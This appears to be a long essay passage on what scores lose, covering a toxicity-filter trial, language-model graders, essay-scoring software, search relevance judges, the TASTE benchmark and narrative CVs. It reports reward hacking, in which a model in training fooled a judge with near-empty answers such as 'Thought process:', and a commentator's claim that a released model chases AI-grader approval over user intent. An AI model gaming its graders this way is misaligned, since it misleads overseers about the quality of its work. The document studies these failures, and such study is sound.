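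The harm also varied with political affiliation. It was 0.19 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, but 0.03 for independents. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts supplied to partisans favoured their own side, 11% favoured the other, and the rest were unclear. When the filter hid a political post that clearly took a side, the post therefore usually favoured the reader's own side. But only about 9% of the toxic posts on Facebook were political, so most of what the filter hid there was about something else.

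This is a good explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the harm itself. The researchers added the loneliness questions after the first round, to find out why people had gotten worse. The 0.34 figure therefore comes only from the second round, and including the later answers from the first round reduces it to 0.21. Nobody randomly assigned people to have more friends in their feeds, so people who had more may have differed in other ways. The comparison with the random-hiding group also doesn't show why toxic posts matter. People quarrel most about whatever everyone is discussing that day, so hiding the same number of polite posts about the day's main story might have made people feel just as left out.

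The harm may also be smaller than the trial found. The researchers had planned to recruit about 2,578 people but enrolled 1,394, and their main analysis covers the 664 who completed the six-week survey and had used the extension. People in the filtered groups were no more likely to drop out than the others, which makes a serious bias less likely. Still, the extension removed only about one item in thirteen, and only on computers, yet the harm was about a third as large as the benefit another trial found from a meditation app. It was also larger than the improvement in well-being, 0.09 standard deviations, that an earlier experiment found when people gave up Facebook for four weeks. Effects this large from such a small change often shrink in larger repeat studies.

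The three-platform experiment offers a partial check. Its Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker used classifiers from the same family for several months, and its effect on well-being was 0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. That is hard to reconcile with a harm of 0.15 if the two experiments did the same thing. But this ranker moved toxic posts down the feed without removing them, so someone who kept scrolling would still find the brother's rant. To measure well-being, the experiment also asked about cheerfulness and calm rather than symptoms. The difference between moving and hiding posts might explain why the results differ, but only an experiment that tests both could confirm it.

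The harm, if it is real, falls on readers and has to be weighed against benefits to others. The experiment didn't measure what happens to the targets of abuse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not want platforms to stop moderating, and they cite evidence that reducing hateful posts can reduce hate crimes.

### What the classifiers cannot read

Perspective doesn't account for who wrote a post, which is an example of a general problem, because classifiers work best on posts that mean the same thing to everybody. Challenging Stereotypes dealt with this by using GPT-4o to filter out satire on Reddit, where getting the joke often requires knowing the community, and sarcasm on X and Facebook. It also filtered out niche posts and posts that a general American audience would not understand. These are sensible precautions for a system that puts strangers' posts into people's feeds, but a feed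 made up entirely of posts that pass would contain few in-jokes or local arguments. Nguyen's dean has much the same problem, because the dean needs grades that make sense to someone who wasn't in the classroom.

A classifier may also not measure what its name suggests. Jigsaw's set included one for "nuance", which Stray and colleagues removed because it mostly detected long comments. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which kept flagging constructive posts. They found these faults by looking at what the classifiers picked out. A company could do the same, but it would have to keep checking as people's language changed.

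Add News avoids some of this because it picks posts by their source and topic, so it doesn't need to judge whether a particular sentence is compassionate or rude. It reduced polarisation as much as the best tone ranker did. But it relies on two organisations' ratings of which news outlets are reliable, and it made people's experiences worse. It also didn't produce the improvement in news knowledge that its designers had hoped for.

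### Who chooses

Replacing engagement with a better-sounding objective also changes who decides what people see. Engagement ranking at least responds to what each user does, however poorly. In the three-platform experiment, a panel of academic judges chose three of the five rankers, and the research team chose the other two, which were based on Jigsaw's classifiers and partly funded by Jigsaw. Participants had no say in which ranker they got. This is normal for an experiment, but a platform that adopted one of the rankers would be making a political choice for millions of people. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. Yet their most successful tone ranker gives posts a lower score for moral outrage, and someone whose neighbours are being evicted may think outrage is the right response.

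Giving users the controls avoids imposing one group's judgement on everybody. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could let people set their own toxicity threshold, or filter friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures. A single threshold is much easier to understand than 19 sliders. But people can adjust a setting sensibly only if they can tell how it affects them. When asked whether anything about their social media had changed, people in the study's filtered groups were no more likely than the others to say that it had.

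For that reason, another of their suggestions seems better. A platform could cover a toxic post with a warning and a button to view it anyway, so the reader still sees that a friend has posted. The classifier would then only have to flag posts that might be unpleasant, and the reader, who knows the friend, could decide whether to look.

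## Whether written criteria and language-model graders keep what scores lose

A toxicity classifier turns the words of a post into a number. A language model can process the whole thread, a description of the community and a page of instructions about sarcasm, then give a verdict with a written explanation. Many developers hope these graders will take into account the context that clicks and counts leave out, cheaply enough to grade millions of items. People once had similar hopes for essay-marking software.

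### Software that marked essays

In 1966 Ellis Page, an American education researcher, began work on a program called Project Essay Grade. Page separated the intrinsic qualities of good writing, such as fluency, from countable features, such as an essay's length or number of commas, which he called "proxes". The program scored each essay by adding up its proxes with fixed weights, and its scores matched teachers' scores about as well as teachers' scores matched one another. The Educational Testing Service's e-rater, which began marking business school admission essays in 1999, used more sophisticated features in much the same way.

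That agreement depended on students trying to write well. In 2001 the company's researchers invited experts to fool e-rater, and one professor got top marks by repeating a few paragraphs 37 times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of MIT's writing programme, and several students built a program that generated an essay from up to three keywords. A commercial grader gave 5.4 out of 6 to an essay that began "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent". E-rater also showed signs of bias. In 2012 the Educational Testing Service's own researchers reported that it marked test-takers from mainland China higher than human readers did, and African American test-takers lower.

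A current language model can easily tell that Perelman's sentence is nonsense, so that trick mostly no longer works. It is less clear whether the features that affect a language model's scores are the ones a careful reader would care about, or whether its judgements remain reliable once people tailor their writing to it.

### How a language-model grader works

In the simplest version, a developer shows the model an item and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The model calculates a probability for each score, so the developer can keep the most likely one or take an average weighted by probability. If the model puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4, the average is 3.4. The developer can also show the model two items and ask which is better. Without further instructions, what counts as "better" depends on what the model learned in training.

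A rubric replaces some of that guesswork with written criteria. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is a large example. In it, 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging a chatbot's answers in 5,000 medical conversations, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and then

score = points for the criteria met / total of all the positive points.

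OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. But the total can still hide what matters. Suppose somebody writes in about chest pain and two chatbots reply:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance | 8 | Yes | No |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 4 | No | Yes |
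| Score | | 50% | 50% |

The grader has read both answers correctly, but their scores are equal even though B could get the patient killed. A designer could fix this case by making the ambulance criterion compulsory, but would have to anticipate it.

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards when training models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues compared models trained this way with models trained on a single overall rating from a language model. The rubric-trained models did better on HealthBench, by up to about 30%. This result supports rubrics, but less strongly than it seems to, because a language model applying a rubric also marked the final test, and training for that kind of marking very likely helped.

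Training a model against a grader can reward bad answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a run in which a judge model compared each answer with a reference solution. The model in training stopped solving problems and produced fewer than 30 tokens, typically an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it, and the judge marked these answers as correct. The researchers largely fixed this by adding empty openings, labelled as wrong, to the judge's training data. Longer answers with more citations, like those from the legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell while its reward rose, are harder to filter out because they look like good work.

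The problem may affect released products. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one experienced user's impression, and it can't show how OpenAI's training produced the behaviour.

### Judging search results

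Search engineers have tested language-model graders more thoroughly than most, because they already had large sets of human judgements to compare them with. They also had a strong reason to try them, since a typical search evaluation takes six trained assessors several weeks of full-time work, according to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025).

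Language models rank search systems in much the same order as people do, but they agree with people less about the best systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites research in which rankings based on a model's judgements had a correlation of at least 0.8 with rankings based on people's, so at least 90% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both. It also cites a study of only the 20 best systems, where the correlation was about 0.51 and roughly a quarter of the pairs changed places. An engineer can probably rely on a model to weed out bad systems, but has much less reason to rely on one to choose between two of the best, which is the more usual problem at a search company.

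The individual judgements are worse than the rankings suggest. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the grades, from 0 to 3, that four small open models and trained assessors gave the same passages. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. They seldom gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, and more often called it slightly or fairly relevant.

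Inflation distorts a ranking only when some items gain more than others. Grades fell when Yu and colleagues had another model shorten passages without changing their meaning, and rose when it padded out passages with low grades. A search system that favours wordy pages could therefore gain an unearned advantage. Research that Yu and colleagues cite suggests that language-model judges may also favour search systems built on language models.

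The models' confidence did not help identify their mistakes, because they were about as sure when they wrongly called a passage relevant (87% to 99%, on average) as when they were right. Checking whether they gave the same answer twice worked better. Yu and colleagues showed the models pairs of passages in both orders, and in 24% to 45% of cases the preference changed with the order. When a model chose the same passage both times, it agreed with the assessors 85% to 93% of the time. An engineer could keep the consistent answers and pay people to judge the rest, though with these models people would still have to judge many of the pairs.

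Saha and colleagues tested whether models that reach the right verdict do so for the right reason. They used two old collections of Wikipedia articles in which assessors had highlighted every passage that answered a query, and asked models to do the same. Given one set of examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini found 72% of the text that people had highlighted in relevant articles from the 2009 collection, and people had also highlighted 62% of the text it selected. It did worse when the useful material was scattered through an article. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, highlighted more than half of the article in about 81% of cases, so its highlights explained little. The study did not compare the models with a second human reader, who would also have marked somewhat different passages, so these figures overstate how far the models fall short of people.

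A grader that can read the whole item may also make little use of it. Mohtadi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge summaries of at most about 80 tokens (some 60 words) instead of the original texts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human assessors and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.583 with summaries and 0.582 with full texts on one collection, and the scores were just as close on the other two. Two of the three collections consist of passages, which have less to cut than long reports. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that context affected a grade just because the grader had it.

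All these studies used models that are small or now fairly old. Stronger models probably make fewer simple reading errors, but someone should check whether they still favor longer text.

### Giving the grader a character

When one model replaces a panel of assessors, the differences among the assessors are lost. Some researchers have tried to restore them by assigning the model different roles. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* used several, including a subject expert, a checker of evidence and someone deliberately chosen to be far removed from the topic. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, that last role was a designer of fashionable nightclubs. The roles mostly made the models a little stricter or more lenient. Large models still ranked the search systems in much the same order, but the rankings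 from small models were less stable.

That stability is reassuring for anyone comparing search engines, but it also suggests that a model assigned the persona of a nightclub designer reads largely as it would under any other persona. The paper cites studies in which assigned personas did not reliably reproduce the variety of real assessors, so finding out how different people read a query still requires asking them.

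Giving a model a personality is more clearly useful as a way to correct its grading. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging with Personality and Confidence* that models told to be disagreeable matched human assessors better than models with no such instruction. For GPT-4o-mini on one collection, agreement on the same kind of scale rose from 0.246 to 0.283. The gain is small, but it would make sense if models usually grade too generously.

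### Judging research proposals

Relevance is a fairly simple quality, but judging whether research is worth doing requires knowledge of the field, a guess about what will work and a view of what matters. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this judgment about AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Each proposal went to four of ten safety researchers, who had between six months and four years of experience. The four scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5.

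Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. Someone who guessed on 92 pairs would usually get between 40% and 60% right, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best score would typically be about 60%. Fable 5's improvement with longer reasoning is better evidence that it has some ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60%, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other 18 models improved with more reasoning in both formats, and all of them scored within the range expected from guessing.

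The researchers' written rubric raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, while three other models gained between one and five points. Adding examples of researchers' preferences had mixed results. Some models used them to identify which techniques particular researchers liked, a shortcut that involved little judgement.

Habits from training can also lead language-model graders to depart from a rubric. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Chatbots are trained to answer the question, so the mistake is understandable, but written criteria are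 supposed to prevent mistakes of this kind.

The human figure needs as much care, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. Commenters on the *TASTE* announcement pointed out that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals, and one calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each. An author conceded in reply that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The models were also at a disadvantage because Claude graders had already filtered the proposals several times for quality. This probably removed the differences that a similar model could easily see.

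The benchmark keeps only clear preferences, which gives it a usable answer key but excludes most of the cases in which reasonable researchers would fund different proposals. Based on the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing earlier work, and talking can settle those. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

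Other benchmarks don't use human raters. *TastyBench* measures good taste by how quickly a paper collects citations, which its makers suspect is a flawed proxy. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven quantities into an index, with the same weights for mathematics, medicine and finance. A model that did well on either would have learned to predict a metric, when it is meant to notice what metrics miss. Measured results are a better standard where they exist, but research on AI safety often involves forecasts about future systems, which nobody can check yet.

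### Narrative CVs

Research funders have tried to keep more context by replacing the list of publications, grants and journal names with a narrative CV, which consists of short written answers. In the Royal Society's version, published in 2019, applicants describe how they have contributed to knowledge, to the development of other people, to the research community and to society. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, later adopted a similar format. An applicant can explain that they published little one year because they were building a dataset that half the field now uses, which a publication count would not show.

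There is little evidence for narrative CVs, though the case for them is easy to understand. Bordignon, Chaignon and Egret reviewed the literature in 2023 and found many opinion pieces and few experiments. Trials have mostly collected applicants' and reviewers' opinions of the format, which can't show whether it helps reviewers pick better researchers.

Research on grant review suggests that writing out judgments in prose doesn't make reviewers agree. In 2018 Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found no agreement in either their scores or their written critiques. The applications had all eventually won funding, so they were probably close in quality, which makes agreement harder.

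Prose can also introduce bias. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied 6,794 anonymous proposals to the Gates Foundation. Women's proposals got lower scores, and differences in wording accounted for the gap. Reviewers preferred broad words, which men used more, over narrow technical ones, and the preferred wording did not predict better research. A narrative CV gives reviewers more wording to judge in this way. It also takes longer to write and read than a list, and it favours people who are comfortable praising themselves in English.

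### Thick evaluations

Qadri and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, go further and question whether an outsider's criteria can work at all for some subjects. They studied how people in South Asia interpret AI-generated images of their own cultures. The term "thick evaluations" recalls the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which records what an act means to the people involved. For example, a person being winked at can usually tell the wink from a twitch that would look the same on camera.

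A thin evaluation might ask whether a picture of a street in Lahore is accurate. Every detail could be right even if the model has drawn a street in a poor neighbourhood twenty times in a row. A resident may object to that pattern, which a tick-box about a single image would not record. In a workshop, residents can raise the objection, disagree about it and explain what they would rather see.

The approach is good at finding what a measure has missed. It offers little evidence of reliability, since a second workshop with different people might raise different complaints, and it is far too slow to run on every new version of a model. The people who attend may also not speak for those who don't. Qadri and colleagues suggest that communities should help design the metrics. That seems the right use for the approach, since participants would help decide what to count, although someone would still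 have to count it.

### Publishing the reasons

A careful reader's score can be better than a count of clicks because the reader has considered the context, but whoever receives the score can't recover that context. The researchers in TASTE recorded separate scores for a proposal's aims and its approach, along with their confidence and written notes, while the benchmark's answer key records only which proposal won. A funder who cares more about feasibility than those researchers did could reweight the separate scores, but couldn't do so knowing only the winner.

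Reporting each criterion separately is therefore the easiest improvement. Readers can tell which chatbot to avoid from the table for the two chest-pain answers, but not from the two scores of 50% alone.

Written reasons can also help people detect a bad grader. Baig and colleagues asked the models to justify each choice in about 100 words. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the justifications seemed to be based mainly on that question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. This led the researchers to hide the question, and accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though that is only about three pairs.

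A grader's stated reasons are less useful as proof that its verdict was sound. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' preferences by up to 25 percentage points, and a model's explanation is unlikely to mention the order. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models' explanations can be plausible but omit what influenced their answers. A developer can test a stated reason by changing the item. If the stated reason for a proposal's low score is that it lacks a control group, adding one should raise the score.

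Somebody also has to read the reasons while they can still change the decision. Nguyen's notes on his students are lost once administrators average the grades. A funder with a thousand applications won't read a thousand explanations, but it could read those for the fifty applications nearest the cut-off, where weighing the same reasons differently would change who gets the money.
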